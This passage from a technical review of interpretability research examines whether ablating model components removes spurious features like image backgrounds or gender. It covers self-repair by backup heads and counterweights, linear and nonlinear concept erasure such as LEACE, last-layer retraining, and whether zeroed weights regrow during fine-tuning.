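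Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that models trained on ImageNet encode useful features redundantly across layers. That is plausible, but the two groups of encoders also differ in their training data. The four with gradual declines were trained on the image collection that the test draws on, while CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on other, much larger collections. The test also measures accuracy over 1,000 classes, which is an ability users want to keep. The evidence that models encode location redundantly is less formal. A large share of DeiT's components could each retrieve pictures of forests and beaches, while in Swin and MaxViT single components responded weakly to any feature but encoded features well in combination. This fits the small gains that Swin and MaxViT made on Waterbirds after ablation, though DINO gained much more despite its gradual decline.

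When several heads respond to the same spurious feature, ablating them one at a time can leave accuracy unchanged, which makes it seem that none of them matter. Suppose an image shows a waterbird on land, where the bird contributes 2 toward "waterbird" and eight heads each contribute −0.5 because of the forest. The total is −2, so the model is wrong. Setting one head's contribution to zero raises the total to −1.5, which is still wrong, and removing four raises it only to 0. The model becomes correct when a fifth is removed.

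Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran into this problem in models that answer questions about pictures. They asked ten such models to name the main object in an image, and blocked a head's access to the image by replacing what it reads there with an average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the answer's score in 80% of cases. They then ranked the heads with a version of COAR's regression and counted two things:

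- how many top heads have to stay on, with all the others blocked, to keep 80% of the score
- how many top heads one has to block to bring the score below 20%

Many more heads had to be ablated to block the cue than had to be kept to preserve it, and the difference grew with model size. So a handful of heads may be enough for a model to use a cue. Because later heads recompute their outputs in this experiment, the number ablated may partly reflect self-repair as well as redundancy. Kim and colleagues mention that possibility but didn't measure it.

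When a component with an unwanted effect is ablated, other components don't always reproduce that effect. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need (2025)* ablated each of the 144 heads in a CLIP model separately and found that removing a single harmful head could improve image retrieval by up to 1.2%. Ablating all the individually harmful heads together improved it further. However, the paper didn't link the harm to a particular spurious feature.

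### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small. If the prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that do more of this copying when the name movers are removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this handover. The intact model's score for the right name is 2.57 higher than its score for the wrong one. Ablating the three name movers lowers this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowers the margin by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85 instead of 0.28. The backups' response therefore prevents roughly two thirds of the loss. Ablating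 the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

These heads are called "backup" heads for their role in this task, but Rushing and Nanda note that they also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had learned backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a player is known for. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time, let the later layers recompute, and recorded how much each one directly raised or lowered the score of the model's original top answer.

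The researchers saw two kinds of response when they ablated an attention layer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they call the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

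The compensation was also fairly predictable on average. For layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Compensation came mostly from attention after early ablations and from the MLPs after later ones.

### A formula for self-repair

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of language models on ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define

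self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score and ablation reduces its direct contribution to zero. If nothing else changed, the score would fall by 2.0. If it falls by only 0.8, the self-repair is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2, or 60% of what the head contributed. When a head with a positive contribution has negative self-repair, the ablation has also reduced the total contribution of later components to the score.

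Compare this head with another whose effect nothing repairs:

| | Direct contribution | Fall in score when ablated | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Head B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

A ranks first by direct contribution, but B ranks first by measured effect. Both rankings are correct for different operations. Deleting A's term from the final sum removes 2.0, but pruning A removes only 0.8 because its backups compensate. Components should therefore be ranked using the same operation that will be used to remove the spurious feature. Even then, the measured effect of pruning A alone underrates A if its backups will be ablated too.

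Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of every model they tested. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely. For the same head, later components might restore almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where the ablation raised the correct token's score. Some heads showed no clear relation between their direct contribution and the effect of ablating them. An average repair rate is therefore a poor guide to repair on any single input, and a rate measured on general text may not apply to the small groups that matter for worst-group accuracy.

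### Rescaling and a few neurons

Part of the repair comes from the rescaling step at the end of the model, which divides the final vector by a number *S* that grows with its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so ablating it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, *S′*, and everything that is left counts for more. Leaving aside any fixed offset,

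new score = (*S*/*S′*) × (old score + change in direct contribution)

If the old score is 12, the head contributed 2.0, and *S*/*S′* is 1.05, the new score is 1.05 × (12 − 2.0) = 10.5. The score falls by 1.5 instead of 2.0, although no other component's output has changed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that this figure is only a rough guide. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount. Rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, *S* shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding *S* fixed. Pruning is a form of zero ablation, so it is especially likely to cause this rescaling.

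For spurious features, however, rescaling is mostly harmless because it multiplies every answer's score by the same factor. If an ablation lowers the score for "waterbird" to 10 and the score for "landbird" to 10.5, rescaling gives 10.5 and about 11, so "landbird" still scores higher. Rescaling can change the model's confidence, and therefore a bias measure based on probabilities, but it can't reverse a change that the ablation made to the model's answer.

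MLP neurons are a more serious source of repair. Some of them counteract an earlier head. If the head adds 1 to a token's score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so it would be hard to prevent the repair by ablating a fixed list of them. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

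### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is the release of an opposing force that was present all along, rather than a reaction to damage. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

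Instead of deleting the core's signal, they turned it down in steps. Call its strength *λ*, where 1 is normal, 0 means that the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 means that it signals the opposite. If a later component *r* switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution to the verdict would stay flat and then jump. They found that it follows a straight line:

contribution of *r* = own*ᵣ* + *γᵣλ*

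Ahmad and colleagues found that the slope *γᵣ* was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components they tested. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well (*R*² between 0.65 and 0.91). The slope was negative for 52 of the 68, which means that these components oppose the core, but less as the core weakens. They call these components counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest.

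This is good evidence, at least on this task, against a backup mechanism that activates only when another component is removed. But it covers only one kind of question, and the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion that counteract other components may not be typical.

A backup and a counterweight affect the removal of a spurious feature very differently, even when the self-repair formula gives them the same score. In an invented example, a head adds 2.0 to the output because of the background. A later component is either a backup, which adds 1.2 once the head is removed, or a counterweight, which subtracts 1.2 as long as it receives the head's output.

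| Influence of the background | Intact | Head's direct contribution removed | Head ablated, later components recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 |
| With a counterweight | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 | 0 − 1.2 = −1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Ablating the head lowers the output by 0.8 in both rows, so the formula gives a self-repair of 1.2 for both. However, more than half of the background's influence survives pruning when there is a backup, while none survives when there is a counterweight. Removing only the head's direct contribution overcorrects in the counterweight case, because the counterweight still receives the head's output and keeps opposing it. The model would then be biased against whatever the background suggests.

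High self-repair is not evidence that the model still uses a spurious feature. A better test is to change the image background after the ablation and see whether the model's answer changes.

The two categories can overlap. GPT-2's backup heads contributed 0.57 to the right name before the ablation and 1.68 after it, so they can find the name without the name movers. Yet Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in this circuit and found that seven follow their law, all with negative slopes. For a repair, the important quantity is own*ᵣ*, the component's contribution when the core carries no signal. If it is large, the component gets the information by another route, and the model will keep using the feature.

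### Newer language models and image encoders

Components often oppose each other in recent language models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 would mean the outputs were unrelated.

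They also scaled a layer's output before it reached the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer counteract it more, and the relation was nearly linear, much as in the true-or-false experiment. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes added something in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model. That looks more like replacing the output than cancelling it. But neighbouring layers in GPT-2 don't reverse each other, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

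Image encoders may behave differently. Patrawala and colleagues cite work finding that different layers of vision transformers tend to produce outputs that point in similar directions. If later layers reinforce earlier ones, ablating a head might remove more than its direct contribution, the reverse of self-repair. This is a guess, because similar outputs don't show how one layer responds to the loss of another. Searches found no direct measurement of self-repair in an image encoder.

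### Which ablations allow self-repair

The CLIP experiments by Gandelsman et al., Yeo et al. and Balasubramanian et al. couldn't have detected self-repair, because they edit only the components' direct contributions, after the later layers have already run on the original outputs.

| Method | What the ablation changes | Can later components respond? |
|---|---|---|
| The three CLIP methods | Terms in the final sum | No |
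| CircuitLasso | Inputs to the final classifier | No |
| COAR-Edit | Weights inside the model | Yes |
| FASP and Attention Pruning | Attention heads inside the model | Yes |
| *Fairness Pruning* | Neurons inside the model | Yes |
| ROBIN and SHIFT | Part of an activation during the run | Yes |

The worst-group accuracy reported for CLIP holds for a model deployed with an edited final sum, but it doesn't carry over to a model with the same heads pruned. The pruned model could do worse if later layers contain backups, or better if they contain counterweights. Heads in the last layer have little after them that could respond, while those in the fourth-last layer have three more attention layers after them. Pruning the chosen heads and comparing worst-group accuracy with the published figure would measure the difference for each model, but none of the three papers reports this.

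When later components can respond to an ablation, the accuracy measured afterward already includes any compensation. COAR's repair for the planted blue square brought accuracy close to its level on images without the square, so compensation can't have restored much of the square's influence. For these methods, self-repair mainly distorts the ranking. FASP scores heads one at a time, so it will underrate a head if later components partly restore that head's effect on bias.

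The self-repair formula can also test Martra and colleagues' inference that other components compensated for the religion neuron they zeroed. Something compensated if the neuron's direct contribution to the biased answer was large but the measured effect of zeroing it was small, whereas if both were small, the neuron never mattered much to the answer.

### Whether models repair spurious features

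The self-repair experiments above all ablated components that helped the model predict what it was supposed to, such as a name, a fact or the next word. None of these experiments tested a spurious feature, and the debiasing studies didn't apply the self-repair formula to one.

Spurious features would probably behave in the same way. During training, a background that predicts the label lowers the loss just as the shape of a beak does, so the model should be as likely to learn several ways of using it. Rushing and Nanda also discuss a tentative explanation of self-repair called the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines a draft of the answer. If one head fails to make a needed change, the signal for that change is still there, and a later head can respond to it. That signal could come from a lake in the background of an image as well as from a name in a sentence.

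But self-repair doesn't always happen, even for wanted abilities. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, don't seem to be repaired. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested 12 cases beyond the name movers, covering four mechanisms. In 11 of them, a component's gain in importance after an ablation correlated positively with its measured share of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Methods that work well on GPT-2's backup heads may therefore be much less reliable on a new feature.

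### Joint ablation and re-ranking

The obvious remedy is to ablate a component together with its backups. COAR and Attention Pruning already ablate many components at once, but random sets rarely contain a particular head and all its backups. Ranking the components again after each removal is more direct.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* explains why a single ranking can't be enough. A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks exactly like a head that never does anything, so no score computed for each head from the intact model can tell them apart. Ranking by how much the effect grows once the main heads are gone does separate them. With invented numbers:

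| | Effect in the intact model | Effect after the main heads are gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Important but unrelated head | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Head that does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A control suggests that the method finds backups for the particular heads removed, rather than heads that react to any disturbance. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 sets most similar to the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead of the name movers identified the backup heads no better than chance (0.40 on average, against about 0.94 for the name movers). Holding the final rescaling fixed raised the name movers' score to 0.98, so rescaling had been adding noise rather than producing the signal.

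The score has one drawback for removing a spurious feature: it measures any change in the model's output. A head could become more important after the ablation because it now supplies more evidence about the bird. When the researchers instead measured how much each head's direct contribution to the right name grew, they identified the backups slightly better (0.97), but that requires knowing in advance which difference in scores to look at. In Waterbirds, one does know, since there are only two answers. An untested adaptation might therefore go as follows:

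1. Ablate the top-ranked component.
2. Run the ablated model on pairs of images that show the same bird on land and on water.
3. Rank the remaining components by how much their contribution to "waterbird" over "landbird" differs within each pair.
4. Ablate the new top component and repeat, until changing the background rarely changes the answer.

Re-ranking the components after each removal would handle both redundancy and backups, because removal continues for as long as any component passes on the background. It would also leave a component alone if the signal it opposes has already gone. The method requires running the model again after every removal, which is practical for a few hundred heads but not for millions of neurons, unless they are removed in batches.

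The larger problem is likely to be damage to other abilities. GPT-2's backup heads copy names in ordinary text, so removing them to make one ablation complete would take away an ability the model uses elsewhere. In an encoder like MaxViT, which spreads features over many components, the procedure might have to remove much of the model before the background stopped affecting the output. Each round should therefore include a test of other abilities and a comparison with ablating random sets of components of the same size.

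## Removing the use of a feature versus removing information about it

The re-ranking procedure stops once changing the background rarely changes the answer. The model's activations may still show quite clearly what the background was. Someone who says that an ablation "removed" a feature could be making any of three claims:

- The model's answer no longer depends on the feature.
- A probe (a simple classifier) can no longer read the feature from the activations.
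- No later computation, however complicated, can recover the feature.

Worst-group accuracy is evidence only for the claim about the answer.

### An answer that ignores a readable background

In this invented example, a CLIP-like model's image vector has two coordinates. The bird captions read the first, where positive means "waterbird", and the background captions read the second, where positive means "water". A shape head adds 1 to the bird coordinate for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. An association head adds 1.5 to the same coordinate when the background is water and −1.5 when it is land. A background head adds 2 or −2 to the background coordinate. For a waterbird on land:

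| | Bird score | Background score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) | −2 (right) |
| Association head zeroed | 1 (right) | −2 (right) |
| Background head zeroed | −0.5 (wrong) | 0 (no answer) |

Zeroing the association head makes the bird answer independent of the background, although the background can still be decoded perfectly. Zeroing the background head doesn't correct the mistake, and a newly trained probe can still recover the background, because the bird coordinate is positive (2.5 or 0.5) for birds on water and negative (−0.5 or −2.5) for birds on land.

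### Heads that link the background to the bird

CLIP seems to have separate heads for recognizing a background and for associating it with a bird. Yeo and colleagues suspected that the heads they had found by contrasting wrong answers with right ones encoded the association. To check, they had CLIP classify the backgrounds of Waterbirds images instead of the birds, and found that different heads contributed most to correct answers. Ablating those heads made CLIP much worse at recognizing backgrounds. Ablating the association heads did little harm to background recognition, or to CLIP's ability to name the bird and the background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean".

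The drop is steep partly because the researchers chose those heads for their contribution to background answers. The more informative result is that CLIP still recognised backgrounds without the association heads. The test used captions rather than a trained probe, so it doesn't measure how much background information survived either ablation.

The intact models recognised gender in the test pictures with 99% accuracy, and they relied on the same heads for this as for their biased answers about occupations. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this overlap occurs because gender is intrinsic to the person and takes up less of the picture than a background does. Another possibility is that whole heads are too coarse a unit to separate the two functions.

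For backgrounds, an experimenter can choose whether to ablate the association heads or the heads that describe scenes. Ablating the association heads should correct the bird answers while preserving the model's ability to describe a scene, but a person reading TextSpan's lists will mostly pick the heads that describe scenes. For gender, an experimenter can't make this choice at the level of heads, so a repair is likely to reduce the model's ability to recognise gender.

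### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

A separate line of research tries to remove the information itself. It began with word vectors, which place occupations closer to "he" or "she" according to stereotype. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two debiasing methods. One deleted the "he minus she" direction from words that aren't gendered by definition, and the other trained new vectors that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then drop. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly stereotyped words still recovered the original gender association for 88.9% of 4,000 others after the first method and 96.5% after the second, compared with over 98% without debiasing. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

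In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed many more directions. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects out the direction it uses, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

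*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated training with a formula. The paper proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average activation, so groups with equal averages get equal average scores. LEACE makes the smallest change that equalises the averages. For a yes-or-no feature, it removes one direction. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, whereas INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

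The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers, at the layer where LEACE was applied, and on the data used to compute the averages. Tests from 2026 show how much each limit matters.

LEACE matches the class averages only approximately on new data. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested seven targets in three language models. LEACE lowered a new linear probe's accuracy on unseen questions from 89.3% to 66.3%, still well above guessing, while removing a random direction had no effect. The paper also tested a softer filter that shrinks the concept's directions without deleting them, and this didn't lower the probe's accuracy. A new probe can compensate with larger weights. Turning a component down may therefore change the model's answer while leaving the information available to a probe.

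After LEACE, nonlinear classifiers recover far more information about an attribute than linear ones do. He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image encoders for 85 pairs of CelebA attributes in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They measured recovery with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new images. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the same new images.

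### How a later layer gets the feature back

Suppose two coordinates, *p* and *q*, are each +1 or −1, with the same sign when the background is water and opposite signs when it is land. Each coordinate averages zero on both backgrounds, so no linear classifier can separate the backgrounds. But |*p* + *q*| is 2 on water and 0 on land, and the network's next layer can compute it as ReLU(*p* + *q*) + ReLU(−*p* − *q*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear classifier can then read the background again.

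*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2 while leaving the whole model trainable. At that layer, a refitted linear probe for the background scored 0.59, close to chance, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes recovered within two layers. LEACE had equalised the average activations for the two backgrounds, but each background's activations still varied around that average in different directions, and the next layer could turn that difference into a linear signal.

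That model was trained with the eraser in place, which may have encouraged the nonlinear encoding. But He and colleagues still found plenty of nonlinear information in frozen encoders, so training under the constraint can't be the only cause. *LEACE* proposes a partial remedy called concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in order, fitting each eraser to activations already changed by the earlier erasers. This removes any linear signal that a layer rebuilds, but again doesn't guarantee the removal of nonlinear signals.

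Newer methods also target information that is encoded nonlinearly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced probe accuracy to near chance in some settings, and found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions were kept. *MANCE* (2026) checks for remaining information by training a new neural network on the erased activations, which is a much harder test than a linear probe. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), users have had to choose between linear methods with proofs and nonlinear methods that work better in practice but offer limited guarantees. It proposes an autoencoder with a nonlinear guarantee, but this depends on conditions that hold for the whole population rather than a sample.

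It is very hard to show that no computation can recover a feature, because a failed probe rules out only probes of that kind. *LEACE* points out that in the worst case activations could hold a feature in encrypted form. It conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, no method can block every nonlinear classifier and also preserve the rest of the activations.

### Probes that find the wrong thing

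Erasure can also remove the wrong information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for gender can also use features of profession when the two are correlated, even if the gender features alone would give perfect accuracy. Projecting out the probe's direction then damages the profession features.

For example, suppose a fair classifier uses only a profession coordinate, and two people both have the value 1 there. Their gender coordinates are 2 and −2. The probe's direction should be (0, 1) but comes out as (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). The classifier used to give both people the same answer, but now gives them opposite answers only because their gender coordinates differ.

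Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted concept, so a good eraser should not have changed the classifiers' answers. In the MultiNLI test, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation above zero. On an artificial dataset, stopping INLP early left the classifier more dependent on the concept than before. A drop in accuracy after erasure is therefore poor evidence that a model was using the erased feature.

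LEACE doesn't train a probe, but correlation causes it a related problem. On the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. Suppose a perfect classifier scores every waterbird 1 and every landbird 0, ignoring the background. Its average score is 0.85 on water and 0.02 on land. LEACE doesn't allow this difference, although it comes entirely from the birds. The simplest way to cancel it is to subtract about 0.84 from every image with a water background:

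| Score | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0 | −0.84 |
| Waterbird | 1 | 0.16 |

A waterbird on water now scores barely higher than a landbird on land. The classifier depends on the background again, but in the opposite direction. He and colleagues prove more generally that when the feature and label are correlated, no linear score can satisfy LEACE's condition, distinguish the classes, and have an average within each class that doesn't depend on the feature.

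They found the same effect in chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where the task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) after erasing information about chest tubes, which doctors often insert to treat it. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. A version that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis lowered the AUROC only to 0.865. In Waterbirds, one could equalise the averages separately for waterbirds and landbirds, or fit LEACE on images with balanced backgrounds.

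### Keeping the features and replacing the last layer

One can also leave all the information in place and change only how the model uses it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 normally on Waterbirds and then tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a model trained with balanced backgrounds. Even a model whose training images contained no mismatched backgrounds reached 94% on grey, though it scored only 38.4% on the normal test. These models had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer gave the background too much weight.

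The repair is to freeze the network, discard its last layer and train a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. A penalty on the weights encourages the new layer to drop features it doesn't need. The results are close to those of Group DRO, which retrains the whole network:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
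| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, with the groups weighted as in the training data. The method needs group labels only for the small balanced set and for tuning.

Ablating direct contributions in CLIP is a cruder version of the same idea, since it sets the weight of some terms in the final sum to zero and leaves the rest at one. A new last layer can give each feature any weight, which helps when features are mixed. Darbinyan and colleagues found that keeping only the most bird-focused neurons helped a ResNet-50 but not DINOv2, whose neurons were less clearly divided between bird and background. They also trained a linear autoencoder to split a ResNet-50's features into a bird part, a background part and a remainder.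 A classifier using only the 20 main directions of the bird part reached 81.7% worst-group accuracy. The classifier that kept every feature but trained on balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, so removing the background information gave no extra benefit.

Retraining only the last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers never learned to represent. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' artificial tests, the proper cue was a small photograph of a car or truck, but a simple digit predicted the label perfectly in training. The network's features then held much less usable information about the photograph. On ImageNet, retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture only from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% for a network trained from scratch on images without normal textures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical images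 in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve results for the worst-performing group, but that the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### When the information itself should go

There is little reason to erase the information from a finished classifier with one job, because the harm comes from answers that depend on the background. Erasure also risks hurting performance on the task, as it did with the X-rays. Even if a probe still finds the feature, the model may not use it. In SHIFT's results, for instance, the 54% gender accuracy was measured on the classifier's answers, and a new probe might have read gender from the same activations much more accurately.

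The case for erasure is stronger when other people will build on the model. If they train a new classifier on its activations, using data in which the background predicts the label, the classifier can learn the old shortcut again. Linear erasure offers only partial protection against this. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured how differently a profession classifier treated men and women in the same profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised it to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Part of the reason may be that the classifier had more than two professions to choose from. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a downstream classifier with two classes can't leak a linearly erased concept through its predictions,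 while one with more classes can leak it completely.

Privacy is the strongest reason to remove information. Hospitals increasingly share image representations instead of the images, and a chest tube reveals that a patient has had invasive treatment. Useful representations can't hide the tube completely, because the diagnosis itself predicts it with an AUROC of 0.886. The realistic aim is to reveal nothing beyond what the diagnosis does. After LEACE, an attacker using only the representations scored 0.804, below 0.886, but the representations still revealed more than the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew that diagnosis scored 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. The version of LEACE fitted within each diagnosis did no better, at 0.767, since it too blocks only linear classifiers. He and colleagues therefore recommend nonlinear erasure, access restrictions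 or data-use agreements where such attacks are a concern.

A probe that measures how much information about the background remains after an ablation has to be run on waterbirds and landbirds separately. On data with the Waterbirds training proportions, a probe that recognised only the bird would guess the background correctly 95% of the time.

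## Durability: whether removal survives further training

Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further, usually for a new task. Durability, the fourth premise in the argument for ablation, means that a removed feature stays unused after this training. Unlike self-repair, which happens within a single run, fine-tuning changes the weights. The feature can return because the ablated component recovers or because other components learn to use it.

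### Three kinds of ablation before training

What training can do to an ablated component depends on how the experimenter switched it off:

- With a run-time ablation, the weights stay intact and extra code replaces the component's output whenever the model runs. ROBIN and SHIFT work this way.
- With zeroed weights, the component is still part of the model, and training can change its weights again. Martra and colleagues zero neurons this way and leave the model's architecture as it was.
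- With physical deletion, the weights no longer exist and the component can't come back.

A run-time ablation works only while its code is running, so the old behaviour returns at once if a developer turns it off to fine-tune the model. If it stays on and replaces the component's whole output with a constant, the component's weights get no training signal, because changing them wouldn't change the model's answer. But the CLIP methods still pass the head's original output to later layers, and fine-tuning could train those layers to add information about the background to the final sum.

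Keeping an ablation on during training has had mixed results. Refitting SHIFT's classifier improved it even though the training biographies were biased, but refitting a profession classifier after LEACE brought back much of its gender gap. Both experiments trained only the final classifier, so the language model could not rebuild the feature.

### When zeroed weights can grow back

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. A weight at zero stays there if its gradient is always zero.

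In the models that Martra and colleagues studied, an MLP neuron has three sets of weights: gate weights *g*, up weights *u* and down weights *d*. For an input *x*, the neuron adds this vector to the running total:

output = SiLU(*g* · *x*) (*u* · *x*) *d*

SiLU is a smooth function that equals 0 at 0 and has a slope of ½ there. Write *δ* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The gradients for the weights are

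for *d*: SiLU(*g* · *x*) (*u* · *x*) *δ*

for *u*: SiLU(*g* · *x*) (*δ* · *d*) *x*

for *g*: SiLU′(*g* · *x*) (*u* · *x*) (*δ* · *d*) *x*

Each gradient is a product that includes the other two sets of weights. If only *d* is zero, its own gradient is generally not zero, so it can grow back. If any two of the three are zero, all three gradients vanish. Martra and colleagues set all three to zero, so their neurons stay dead under plain gradient descent even though the weights are trainable. (Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, doesn't change this. Momentum left over from training before the ablation could.)

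Ma and colleagues prune an attention head by zeroing its values, the vectors it copies from other tokens. Suppose a developer makes this permanent by setting the head's value weights *W*ᵥ to zero and leaves its output weights *W*ₒ alone. If *x̄* is the average of the inputs, weighted by the head's attention, the head's output is *x̄W*ᵥ*W*ₒ and the gradients are

for *W*ᵥ: *x̄*ᵀ*δW*ₒᵀ

for *W*ₒ: (*x̄W*ᵥ)ᵀ*δ*

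The gradient for *W*ₒ is zero at first, but the gradient for *W*ᵥ isn't. For example, replace the matrices and vectors with single numbers. Let *x̄* be 2, the value weight 0 and the output weight 0.5, and suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit the output rises. The value weight's gradient is then −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the value weight to 0.1 and the head's output from 0 to 0.1. The head still attends to the same tokens as before, such as a person's name, so it only has to relearn what to copy from them.

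| Weights set to zero | Can the component recover under plain gradient descent? |
|---|---|
| One of a gated neuron's gate, up and down weights | Yes |
| Any two, or all three | No |
| A head's value weights only | Yes |
| A head's value and output weights | No |

Whether a removed component stays dead can depend on the training method. LoRA, a common and lightweight form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. In the correction to the output weights, all the attention heads in a layer share one of these thin matrices. Training the other heads can therefore give a dead head non-zero output weights, and its value weights then start to receive a gradient. A gated neuron whose gate, up and down weights are all zero stays dead under standard LoRA, because the corrections to its gate and up weights start at zero and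 never receive a gradient.

### Why other components may learn the feature

Even deleting a component guarantees only that the component itself won't return. Further training still updates the remaining components, and they can relearn the spurious feature if it predicts the labels in the new data, because using it lowers the loss.

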